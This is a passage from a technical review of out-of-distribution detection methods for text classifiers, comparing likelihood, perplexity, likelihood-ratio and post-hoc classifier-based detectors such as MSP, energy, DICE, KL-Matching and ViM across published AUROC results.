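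Their result fits the pattern from RoBERTa, but it is weak evidence about unseen classes. The safe prompts are instructions and questions to an assistant, whereas OffensEval consists of tweets, so the two differ in harmfulness and also in source and style, which a frozen encoder is good at distinguishing. In a separate comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues found an AUROC of 94.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 73.3% for Euclidean distance. The two distances would rank texts identically if the embeddings of current models varied equally in every direction, so the 21-point gap means the covariance matrix is still worth estimating when there are enough texts.

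## Likelihood detectors, and why the kind of shift matters

The detectors described so far compute their scores from a classifier's output or an encoder's embedding. A likelihood detector instead fits a probability model to the ID inputs and flags inputs that the model assigns low probability. It needs no class labels, and its training is independent of the classification task, so training doesn't push the model to discard features that the task doesn't use.

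For text, the probability model is usually a language model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. The likelihood of a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the product of those predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Some image models, such as PixelCNN, work the same way with pixel values in place of tokens.

### How unfamiliar inputs get high likelihoods

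Likelihood failed badly as a detector on images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, a generative image model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave higher likelihoods on average to house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 test photographs. The house numbers took 2.39 bits per colour value and the photographs 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each picture, the average difference was about 3,300 bits. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, two other types of generative model, failed in the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood.

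Part of the explanation is that a region of high density can contain almost no samples. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. Images with little variation can fall near the centre and get a higher density than any training image. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. Lu and colleagues describe a later method, LID, which also estimates the local dimension of the model's learned manifold to check whether the region around a high-density input holds a meaningful amount of probability. Outlier exposure is another remedy.

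A more accurate density model wouldn't necessarily help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs have a mean of 0, OOD inputs have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. The correct ID density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, for an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far to the left ranks inputs by how far left they are, and reaches 92.1%. The best possible score is the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x \mid \text{ID})$, and the ID likelihood gives only the denominator.

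Text has its own versions of the house-number failure, and the simplest comes from length. Every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so short texts tend to have higher likelihoods whatever they are about. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups gave nearly every SST-2 sentence a higher likelihood than nearly every newsgroup post, so likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.8% for detecting the SST-2 sentences as out-of-distribution.

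Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A high perplexity suggests an OOD text. If four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the likelihood is 1/64 and the perplexity is 2.83. Repeating that pattern over eight tokens lowers the likelihood to 1/4,096 but leaves the perplexity at 2.83. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) defines perplexity this way, uses it to estimate how unfamiliar a statement is to a language model, and finds that it correlates strongly with how often the statement's word sequences occur in the pretraining data. The formula printed in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* lacks the minus sign and so gives the inverse of perplexity. This doesn't affect the results, because the paper's rule is that low scores mean OOD.

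Perplexity is low for any predictable text, including unfamiliar text that repeats itself. Suppose a 20-token passage has an average negative log-probability of 3, which is a perplexity of 20. Someone then adds a four-token phrase five times. The model predicts the phrase almost perfectly after the first copy, so the 20 new tokens might average 0.5. The perplexity of the whole passage falls to 5.8, even though the addition has made it stranger. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes the same difficulty in working out whether a text was in a model's training data, because repetition and common phrases let a model predict texts it has never seen.

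### Semantic and background features

MSP and perplexity respond to different parts of a text. Arora and colleagues explain this by dividing an input's features into semantic features $\phi_s$, whose distribution depends on the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, whose distribution does not. They assume that the two sets are independent:

$$p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$$

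Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities as

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term is the same for every class, so it cancels. Replacing "movie" with "book" throughout a review should leave MSP unchanged, but it lowers $p(x)$ through the factor $p(\phi_b)$.

The derivation needs slightly more than the stated assumptions, because semantic and background features must also be independent within each class, which does not follow from their being independent overall. The derivation also concerns the true class probabilities, while a trained classifier can pick up background features that happened to correlate with the labels. But Chen, Yang and colleagues found in probing experiments that fine-tuned RoBERTa does lose information about length and word order, so real classifiers seem to move toward what the theory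 predicts.

Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the detectors used the true class probabilities and the true density, so there was no training error. They drew ID points from two Gaussian clusters in 200 dimensions, one for each class. The cluster means differed only in the semantic dimensions. For semantic shift, they fixed 40 semantic and 160 background dimensions and varied how many semantic features the OOD points shared with the ID points. For background shift, they moved both clusters along the background dimensions and varied how many of the 200 dimensions were background rather than semantic.

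Class probabilities generally detected semantic shift better than density did. The gap was smaller when both detectors were close to perfect or close to chance. Under background shift, only density improved as the shift grew.

A calculation in the same setting shows why. Let the class means be +1 and −1 in each of the 40 semantic dimensions, and let every feature have a variance of 1. If an OOD point loses the class signal in four semantic dimensions, the classifier's log-odds fall from about 80 to 72, with a standard deviation of 12.6, and its AUROC is about 67%. The squared distance to the cluster mean, which determines the density, rises only from 200 to 204, with a standard deviation of 20. Density's AUROC is therefore about 56%, because random variation in the 160 background dimensions is much larger than the rise in distance. If instead every background feature moves by 0.5, the squared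 distance rises to 240 and density's AUROC is about 90%, while the log-odds do not change, so the classifier's AUROC is exactly 50%.

### Fourteen pairs of datasets

For real text, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the ID texts to measure perplexity and RoBERTa-base on the labelled task to measure MSP. The models are similar in size, with 117 and 110 million parameters, but they were pretrained differently and provide different kinds of score.

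In two of the 14 pairs, the OOD texts came from unseen classes, and MSP had the higher AUROC on both. With the five largest HuffPost news topics as ID and the other 36 as OOD, MSP scored 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. With four of the 14 classes in DBPedia, a collection of text from Wikipedia, as ID and the rest as OOD, MSP scored 88.8% and perplexity 75.4%. On DBPedia, however, perplexity wrongly flagged fewer ID texts than MSP when both detectors were set to catch 95% of the OOD texts.

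Arora and colleagues' word-count "oracle" is not an upper bound on detection performance, although they intended it as one. It learns from labelled ID and OOD texts, yet it scores 72.0% on the news topics, seven points below MSP. A linear model on word counts can miss differences that RoBERTa captures, even when RoBERTa has seen no OOD examples.

The other 12 pairs tested background shift. Six paired sentiment datasets with one another, and six used SNLI, MNLI and RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives AUROCs in percent, ordered by how much the classifier's accuracy changed between its own test data and the OOD data.

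| ID texts | OOD texts | Change in accuracy (points) | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RTE | −22.6 | 94.6 | 78.7 |
| SNLI | MNLI | −12.2 | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | −9.3 | 98.9 | 85.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | −8.3 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | −6.3 | 96.9 | 82.6 |
| Yelp | IMDB | −5.0 | 86.6 | 61.8 |
| MNLI | SNLI | −4.4 | 75.7 | 56.1 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | −1.8 | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| IMDB | Yelp | −0.1 | 77.9 | 67.1 |
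| SST-2 | Yelp | +0.6 | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| RTE | MNLI | +2.2 | 81.4 | 55.5 |
| RTE | SNLI | +6.9 | 81.2 | 45.1 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12, all except MNLI against RTE. It also did better on all 20 pairings of five MNLI genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations, where MSP scored between 45.3% and 59.2%. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different classifier, BART trained on MNLI. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty also accepted more than 95% of SNLI examples.

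Two further experiments varied the amount of shift. The first added unrelated passages to SST-2 sentences, from Wikipedia for the ID texts and from online comments for the OOD texts. Perplexity became more effective as the passages got longer. The second moved news topics from ID to OOD, and MSP became more effective as more topics moved.

The evidence that MSP is better for semantic shift comes from only two unseen-class pairs, so it is much weaker than the evidence that perplexity is better for background shift. Model size also matters, since MSP nearly caught up with perplexity on IMDB against Yelp when the models were RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 medium. Arora and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier may retain some background features.

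### Whether a shifted text needs rejecting

A sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data. Perplexity detects the Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 98.7%, so a system that rejected texts by perplexity would refuse many that the classifier handles well. MSP reaches only 57.5%, but the classifier's accuracy on Yelp justified its confidence. Arora and colleagues make the same point and suggest that, where background shift dominates, improving the classifier's performance across domains may be more useful than detecting the shift. They add that abstaining can still be the better choice in areas such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

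The table supports their point more strongly than the single example does. On the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, MSP's AUROC was between 75.6% and 85.9%. On the other seven, it was between 45.1% and 67.1%. Perplexity shows no such pattern, since two of its highest scores are for SST-2 against IMDB and Yelp, where the classifier lost almost no accuracy. MSP therefore roughly indicates whether the classifier will make more mistakes, while perplexity indicates whether the text comes from a different source. The accuracy figures only roughly measure the harm done by each shift, because some datasets are harder than others for any classifier.

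Li and colleagues make a similar argument about images. Hospitals may want a model that works on images from another hospital's scanner rather than one that flags them all.

### Challenge sets

Neither detector did well on datasets built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The ID data were IMDB for the first row below and MNLI for the others. Each MNLI example has a premise and a hypothesis. Figures are AUROCs in percent.

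| OOD set | How it differs | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual IMDB | small edits reverse a review's sentiment | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| HANS | template sentences share many words, but one does not follow from the other | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Negation | hypothesis ends with "and false is not true" | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| Word overlap | hypothesis ends with "and true is true" | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| Length mismatch | premise ends with "and true is true" five times | 19.6 | 51.6 |
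| Spelling errors | one premise word has a spelling mistake | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Antonyms | one sentence repeats the other with an opposite word | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | the answer depends on numbers | 27.5 | 75.8 |

Perplexity fell below chance on six of the eight sets. The three sets where it did worst all contain heavy repetition, either of an added phrase or of the premise in the hypothesis. Arora and colleagues note that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector. They attribute MSP's failures to misleading cues. For example, a classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another will be confident on HANS, where that cue is wrong.

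These results also limit the rule that perplexity suits background shift. The paper classifies HANS, negation, word overlap, length mismatch and spelling errors as background shifts, but perplexity performed best only on HANS. The paper attributes the negation and word-overlap results to the small size of the change. The spelling result is harder to explain, because a misspelt word ought to raise perplexity, yet the AUROC was 43.9%.

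### Comparing two likelihoods

A likelihood ratio is meant to cancel the part of an input's likelihood that is unrelated to the ID classes. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed the method for DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They trained a network on short sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on sequences from classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a sequence belongs to one of the known classes.

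Their correction uses a second network, the background model $p_0$:

1. Copy the training sequences and replace a random share of the letters, typically 10% to 20%.
2. Train the background model on the damaged copies. The damage destroys the longer patterns specific to each class but leaves most of the general statistics intact.
3. Score a new input by $\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$, where $p$ is the model trained on the original data. A low score suggests an OOD input.

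For a sequence model, the score is the sum of the log-ratios at each position. In a request to set an alarm, both models might give the word "the" a probability of 0.2, so it adds nothing to the score. If the main model gives "alarm" a probability of 0.1 and the background model gives it 0.001, that word adds 4.6.

The same correction worked on images. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits have more black around them, so they got higher likelihoods than the clothing.

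*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to dialogue by replacing half the words in each training request with random ones. They tried drawing the replacements uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, and in proportion to its square root. The table gives AUROCs in percent, and each row shows the likelihood ratio's best-scoring version.

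| ID inputs | OOD inputs | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | handwritten digits | 8.9 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 9.5 | 93.1 |
| Bacterial DNA | later-discovered bacteria | 62.6 | 75.5 |
| SNIPS requests | held-out intents | 81.7 | 94.0 |
| ROSTD requests | unsupported requests | 95.4 | 96.4 |

The ratio does better in every row, but choosing the noise can require OOD data. Ren and colleagues tuned the noise on a separate set of OOD inputs, although they report that simulated inputs also work. On ROSTD, only the square-root version helped. The other two lowered the AUROC to 94.7% and 93.6%, which contradicts Gangal and colleagues' statement that ratios always beat plain likelihood.

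Other detectors transferred less evenly between these kinds of data. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance scored 94.2% on clothing against digits, second to the likelihood ratio, but 52.5% on DNA, the lowest of any method they tried. They suggest that the new bacteria are too closely related to the known ones, whereas digits look nothing like clothes. If so, these results don't separate the effect of a harder OOD set from the effect of changing the kind of data.

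Gangal and colleagues also used class labels by training a generative classifier, which learns a language model $p(x \mid y)$ for each class. They scored requests by $\sum_y p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Combined with a background model, this reached 98.2% on ROSTD, while MSP from their small recurrent classifier reached only 70.8%. Fine-tuned RoBERTa later reached 99.3% with MSP on the same dataset, so the ratio's apparent advantage over MSP depended largely on a weak classifier.

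### The ratio of a pretrained to a fine-tuned model

A pretrained language model can take the place of the noise-trained background model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* scores a text by

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

where a high score suggests OOD. Fine-tuning on the ID texts raises their probability, so they score low. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test is the ratio of the true OOD and ID probabilities. Nobody knows the true OOD distribution, so the pretrained model stands in for it, on the assumption that OOD texts will be ordinary human language. Using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that every string of characters is equally probable among OOD inputs.

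The table gives AUROCs in percent for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. For spam, the model was fine-tuned on legitimate messages only.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| ROSTD | unsupported requests | 96.0 | 99.4 |
| SNIPS | two held-out intents | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| CLINC150 | unsupported requests | 82.1 | 91.7 |
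| Enron emails | spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
| SpamAssassin emails | spam | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Text messages | spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |

The jump from 0.8% to 100% exaggerates what the pretrained model contributes. The baseline is the likelihood of the whole text, which length distorts. Perplexity would have removed most of that distortion, but the comparison doesn't include it. Frozen RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance also comes close to 100% on both newsgroup pairs, with a small fraction of the computation.

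CLINC150 is a better test because its unsupported requests resemble the supported ones. The ratio scored 91.7% there, well below the 98.2% for Mahalanobis distance on an encoder fine-tuned with the intent labels. The paper attributes this gap to CLINC150's 150 classes, which give a label-based method much more to learn from. On SNIPS, which has five ID classes, the ratio scored higher, at 99.3% to 97.8%. A larger model did not help on CLINC150, where the 13-billion-parameter version scored 91.5%.

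Earlier work had found the ratio unimpressive. In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested several language-model likelihoods and proposed a method based on clustering and contrastive learning. Their method beat the ratio when both language models were versions of GPT-2. With Llama 2, the ratio beat their method, but on CLINC150 only by 91.7% to 90.2%.

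Pretraining can also harm a perplexity detector that uses no ratio. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on ID texts, starting from either pretrained or random weights. Random weights gave the higher AUROC on both CLINC150 (91.7% against 89.8%) and SST (96.6% against 92.7%). They suggest that the pretrained model had already been trained on text like the OOD examples, so those examples had low perplexity too. Dividing by the pretrained model's probability addresses the same problem by cancelling the effect of pretraining. On CLINC150, the small model trained from random weights matched the Llama 2 ratio, though the comparison is rough because the experimental set-ups differed.

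The assumption about OOD texts is often wrong for spam. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, and many SpamAssassin emails contain technical headers. Neither looks like ordinary language, so the pretrained model also gives these texts low probabilities, and the ratio detects them less well. Replacing the pretrained model with one fine-tuned on spam raised the AUROC on text messages from 86.6% to 100.0%, but this requires examples of the inputs the detector is meant to catch.

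The ratio also works poorly on short inputs. In tests on a Llama 2 model specialised in mathematics, it had to separate competition problems from general-knowledge questions. It scored 21.4% and 13.0% against two sets of general questions when computed on the question alone. The scores rose to 63.8% and 61.4% when it was computed on the model's answer, because the model tended to answer ordinary questions with needless calculations. A text classifier produces only a label, so there is no generated answer to score.

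## Eight image detectors compared on the same text classifier

Most of the comparisons so far cover two or three detectors, and each team trained its own classifiers. Baran and colleagues ran eight post-hoc detectors on the same classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each of seven in-distribution datasets with five random seeds, giving 35 classifiers. The detectors were MSP, energy, nearest-neighbour distance, ViM, ReAct, DICE, GradNorm and KL-Matching. The comparison omits Mahalanobis distance, which did best in several earlier text experiments, so the results don't show whether any of the eight beats it.

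### ReAct and DICE

Both methods change how the network turns the embedding $h$ into logits and then compute the ordinary energy score.

ReAct caps large activations, which are the individual numbers in the embedding:

$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed in *ReAct* that unfamiliar images tend to produce a few very large activations, which push up the logits and make the classifier overconfident. They cap each activation at $c$, set so that 90% of activations on ID data fall below it. Suppose an OOD image has activations (0.5, 0.8, 6.0), an ID image has (0.9, 0.8, 0.9), and every weight for the predicted class is 1. The logits are 7.3 and 2.6, so the OOD image looks more familiar. With a cap of 1, they become 2.3 and 2.6, so the ID image correctly looks more familiar.

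With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, ReAct raised the energy score's average AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the share of out-of-distribution images accepted fell from 58% to 31%.

DICE removes weights instead. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, measure how much each unit $i$ contributes on average to the logit of each class $k$:

$$V_{ik} = w_{ik}\,\overline{h_i}$$

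Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight and $\overline{h_i}$ is the unit's mean activation over the ID data. DICE keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. The reasoning is that a class depends on relatively few units, and the others add noise when the input is unfamiliar. On ImageNet, DICE raised the energy score's AUROC from 86.2% to 90.8%.

Each method has one setting, chosen in its paper using images of random noise. Sun and Li removed 90% of the weights for CIFAR and 70% for ImageNet.

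### GradNorm and KL-Matching

Training a network involves computing gradients, which show how a loss would change if each weight changed slightly. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient as the detector score. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the classifier's output and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. They then add up the absolute gradients over the weights of the last layer. The result is a product of two factors:

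$$S(x) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big)$$

The first factor is the size of the embedding, and the second measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. If only the top class has a probability above $1/K$, the second factor equals $2(\text{MSP} - 1/K)$. GradNorm is then MSP, shifted by a constant and multiplied by the size of the embedding. On ImageNet, GradNorm's average AUROC was 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for energy on the same network.

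KL-Matching compares the whole set of class probabilities with a template for each class. The template $d_k$ is the average output for validation inputs that the classifier assigns to class $k$. A new input gets the score

$$S(x) = -\min_k \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{d_{kj}}$$

so it looks familiar if its probabilities resemble one of the templates. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) explains the method as a remedy for large numbers of classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes may have several similar dog breeds among them, and an ordinary photograph of a husky can split its probability between two or three. MSP is then low, but the template for "husky" has the same split, so KL-Matching still accepts the photograph. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that it performs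 about as well as the simpler rule of using the largest logit.

### The results on text

Baran and colleagues merged the 42 HuffPost news topics into 17, trained a classifier on headlines from the seven largest, and used the other ten as unseen classes. They also tested this classifier on tweets, reviews, foreign-language texts and shuffled headlines. On the 20 Newsgroups dataset, they trained on one of three groups of topics (computers, politics or sports) and treated the other two as OOD. They did the same with the review collections IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp. They count the newsgroup tests as semantic shift and the review tests as background shift. In total, they ran 20 tests.

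The table gives AUROCs in percent. The two columns of means are averages over six pairs of datasets each, calculated from the published results.

| Detector | Unseen news classes | Newsgroups, mean | Yelp against IMDB | Reviews, mean | Shuffled headlines, known topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 80.1 | 96.6 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 67.6 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 98.1 | 88.6 | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 95.7 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 60.1 |
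| ReAct | 77.5 | 95.6 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 60.0 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 95.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 60.5 |
| MSP | 74.2 | 93.0 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 |
| KL-Matching | 62.9 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 53.3 | 26.8 | 47.8 | 51.2 |

Baran and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour distance or ViM over MSP. On the reviews, both scored about ten points higher than every other detector. On unseen news classes, they beat MSP by about six points and were effectively tied with each other, since each varied by 0.2 points between seeds.

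A detector with an AUROC of 80% is still a weak filter. With the threshold set so that 95% of ID headlines pass, ViM let through 71.5% of the headlines from unseen classes, nearest neighbour 73.9% and MSP 82.3%. All FPR95 figures in this comparison use this threshold rule.

The advantage over MSP can also disappear at a strict threshold. With SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, nearest neighbour had the higher AUROC (87.2% against 83.2%), but it let through 88.3% of the IMDB reviews, while MSP let through 77.7%. The nearest-neighbour figure varied by about 11 points between seeds.

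The detectors mostly missed shuffled headlines on known topics, but shuffling made headlines on unseen topics easier for all eight methods to detect. Nearest neighbour's score rose from 80.1% to 88.7%. One possible reason is that an intact headline on an unseen topic can closely resemble a known topic, while a random mixture of words from many headlines rarely does.

### Energy's advantage and the number of classes

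Baran and colleagues conclude that energy, ReAct and GradNorm beat MSP only under semantic shift. But all three review classifiers have two classes, while the newsgroup classifiers have four or five. With two classes, energy and MSP rank texts almost identically, as derived earlier, so energy could not have beaten MSP on the reviews under any kind of shift.

The published figures fit this explanation closely.

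| Classifier | Classes | Accuracy (%) | Energy minus MSP, AUROC points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three review classifiers | 2 | 94 to 97 | −1.1 to −0.1 |
| Sports newsgroups | 4 | 97.5 | +1.2 and +1.3 |
| Politics newsgroups | 4 | 94.7 | +1.6 and +2.0 |
| Computer newsgroups | 5 | 89.2 | +4.8 and +5.1 |
| News headlines (unshuffled OOD texts) | 7 | 82.4 | +3.0 to +10.0 |

The classifiers with more classes are mostly less accurate, which could also give energy more room to improve on MSP. But the politics and IMDB classifiers are both 94.7% accurate, and energy did better than MSP on politics and worse on IMDB.

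The tweets are a better test of whether energy helps only under semantic shift. Their topics are similar to those of the headlines but their sentences are built very differently, so much of the change is in style. Energy still had its largest lead over MSP on the tweets, with 84.8% against 74.8%. This suggests that the number of classes matters more than the kind of shift, although some tweets may also be about topics that the news classifier never saw. Training on reviews labelled with one to five stars and testing on reviews from another source would separate the two explanations more cleanly.

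Having more classes makes it possible for energy to outperform MSP but doesn't guarantee it. In Zhang and colleagues' harder, "near" image tests, energy scored within one point of MSP with 10, 100, 200 and 1,000 classes.

GradNorm can differ from MSP even with two classes, because of the embedding-size factor. That factor hurt performance on the reviews, where GradNorm scored below MSP on all six pairs, by 5.5 to 14.4 points. The problem is worse because two-class classifiers are often very confident. Two reviews with MSPs of 0.99 and 0.97 have second factors of 0.98 and 0.94, so the less confident review ranks higher if its embedding is just 5% larger. On the newsgroups and the headlines, GradNorm beat MSP in every test, so the embedding's size was probably informative there. A practitioner could not know in advance whether the embedding-size factor would help or hurt.

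### KL-Matching fails when there are few classes

KL-Matching scored 32.0% with IMDB as ID and Yelp as OOD, much worse than guessing. Its formula shows how this can happen with two classes. Suppose the template for "positive" is (0.98, 0.02), and consider three reviews:

| Probability of "positive" | KL divergence from the template |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.016 |
| 0.97 | 0.002 |
| 0.70 | 0.577 |

The template is an average, and most ID reviews are more confident than average, so the most confident review is further from the template than the slightly less confident one. KL-Matching therefore penalises typical ID texts, while OOD texts with somewhat lower confidence are closer to the template and look more familiar.

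This affects only the ranking among confident texts. With this template, no review with confidence above 0.98 can have a divergence greater than about 0.020, and every review below about 0.94 exceeds that. KL-Matching and MSP therefore flag the same reviews once the confidence threshold is low enough, as it usually is when set to pass 95% of ID reviews. The shares of OOD reviews they let through differ by at most 0.3 points on every review pair. On IMDB against Yelp, both let through 92.3%, although KL-Matching's AUROC was 32.0% and MSP's was 76.0%. (The match also shows that the 95% refers to ID texts, since it would not occur if the detectors had to catch 95% of OOD texts.) Baran and colleagues rank KL-Matching among the two worst methods because of its AUROC, but at a strict threshold on two-class tasks it performs about the same as MSP.

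The problem should shrink as the number of classes grows, because the templates then contain more than one level of confidence. Comparing the text results with the "near" image results of Zhang and colleagues shows this pattern.

| ID data | Kind | Classes | KL-Matching minus MSP, AUROC points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, mean of six pairs | text | 2 | −32.2 |
| Newsgroups, mean of six pairs | text | 4 or 5 | −14.8 |
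| News headlines, unseen classes | text | 7 | −11.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | images | 10 | −8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | images | 100 | −3.7 |
| ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet | images | 200 | −2.6 |
| ImageNet | images | 1,000 | +0.6 |

The gap narrows at every step, with no visible break between text and images. The datasets differ in many other ways, but KL-Matching might well work better on a text classifier with 150 intents than on an image classifier with ten classes. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of classes, but this only becomes a problem with tens of thousands of classes.

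### Whether retuning would rescue DICE

DICE missed more than 90% of the OOD texts in 19 of the 20 tests. Baran and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original paper, so the fraction of weights that DICE removes came from experiments on images.

DICE would have done better on unseen news classes if it had removed no weights. It would then be identical to the energy score, which scored 77.6% against 58.2% for DICE. Any search that included zero could have found this setting, given suitable validation data. The original search used images of random pixels as validation data. Text has no direct equivalent, though random sequences of tokens would be one candidate.

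Still, the copied setting is probably not the only reason DICE did poorly on text. On CIFAR-10, removing any share of the weights from 10% to 90% gave an AUROC of 94.9%, so DICE isn't generally sensitive to this choice. DICE can also fail on images after tuning. When Zhang and colleagues tuned it on separate validation images, it scored 78.3% on the near CIFAR-10 test, compared with 87.6% for energy.

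The way DICE ranks weights may be a poor fit for RoBERTa. Image networks of the kind Sun and Li used apply ReLU to their activations, which turns negative values into zero, while RoBERTa's embeddings contain both positive and negative values. Suppose a unit has an activation of +2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, with a weight of 1 for the "positive" class. It separates the classes perfectly, but its mean activation over a balanced training set is zero, so its average contribution is also zero. A second unit has an activation of 3 for every review and a weight of 0.1. It can't distinguish the classes, but DICE ranks it higher because its average contribution is 0.3. In a network with ReLU, the first unit would have an activation of 2 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, so its average contribution would be 1 and DICE would rank it above the second.

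If this is what happened, the remaining units might track properties unrelated to the classes, such as length. DICE's results on the reviews are consistent with that. It scored 26.8%, 34.5% and 35.4% where the OOD reviews were longer on average than the ID reviews, and 49.6%, 55.8% and 84.6% where they were shorter. The news classifier does not fit the pattern, since DICE scored 76.6% on IMDB reviews, which are more than 20 times as long as the headlines. Checking which units DICE keeps in a fine-tuned RoBERTa would show whether this explanation is correct.

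ReAct had a milder version of the same difficulty. Its cap on activations did almost nothing on text, where it stayed within 0.7 points of plain energy in all 20 tests. Sun and colleagues attribute the large activations partly to batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from the training data. Those averages are wrong for unfamiliar images, so some activations become very large. RoBERTa uses layer normalisation, which computes its averages from the input itself. This may explain ReAct's small effect on text. On images, ReAct added 6.8 points of AUROC with batch normalisation and 6.1 with weight normalisation, but only 2.1 with group normalisation, which also computes its averages from each input.

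### ViM and the length of the training texts

ViM did unusually badly when the news classifier received long reviews. On IMDB, its AUROC was 90.6%, compared with 96.6% for MSP and 99.8% for nearest neighbour. At the strict threshold, it let through 86.5% of the reviews (FPR95), compared with 19.6% for MSP and 0.2% for nearest neighbour. ViM's two results can occur together if the typical review gets a higher outlier score than about 90% of headlines but a lower one than the top 5%.

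The energy score alone reached 99.6% on the same test. ViM differs from energy only in adding the length of the residual (the part of the embedding outside the training subspace), so the residual must have made ViM's result worse, presumably because many headlines had residuals at least as long as those of the reviews. Baran and colleagues suggest that ViM is sensitive to long texts from another source when the classifier was trained on short ones.

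The length of the training texts also predicts which of the two best methods, ViM or nearest neighbour, does better. The headlines and the SST-2 texts average about ten words, and nearest neighbour beat ViM in all ten tests that used them as ID data. The other ID datasets average between 133 and 407 words, and ViM won nine tests out of ten on those. The type of shift is a weaker predictor. Baran and colleagues take ViM's wins in all six newsgroup tests as evidence that it suits semantic shift, but it was slightly behind nearest neighbour on unseen news classes, which are also a semantic shift.

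Only two of the seven ID datasets have short texts, so this pattern needs more testing. Still, it suggests that someone who classifies search queries or chat messages should try nearest-neighbour distance first.

### The same test with differently trained classifiers

The MSP results quoted earlier from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* cover the same six review pairs, also with RoBERTa-base. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

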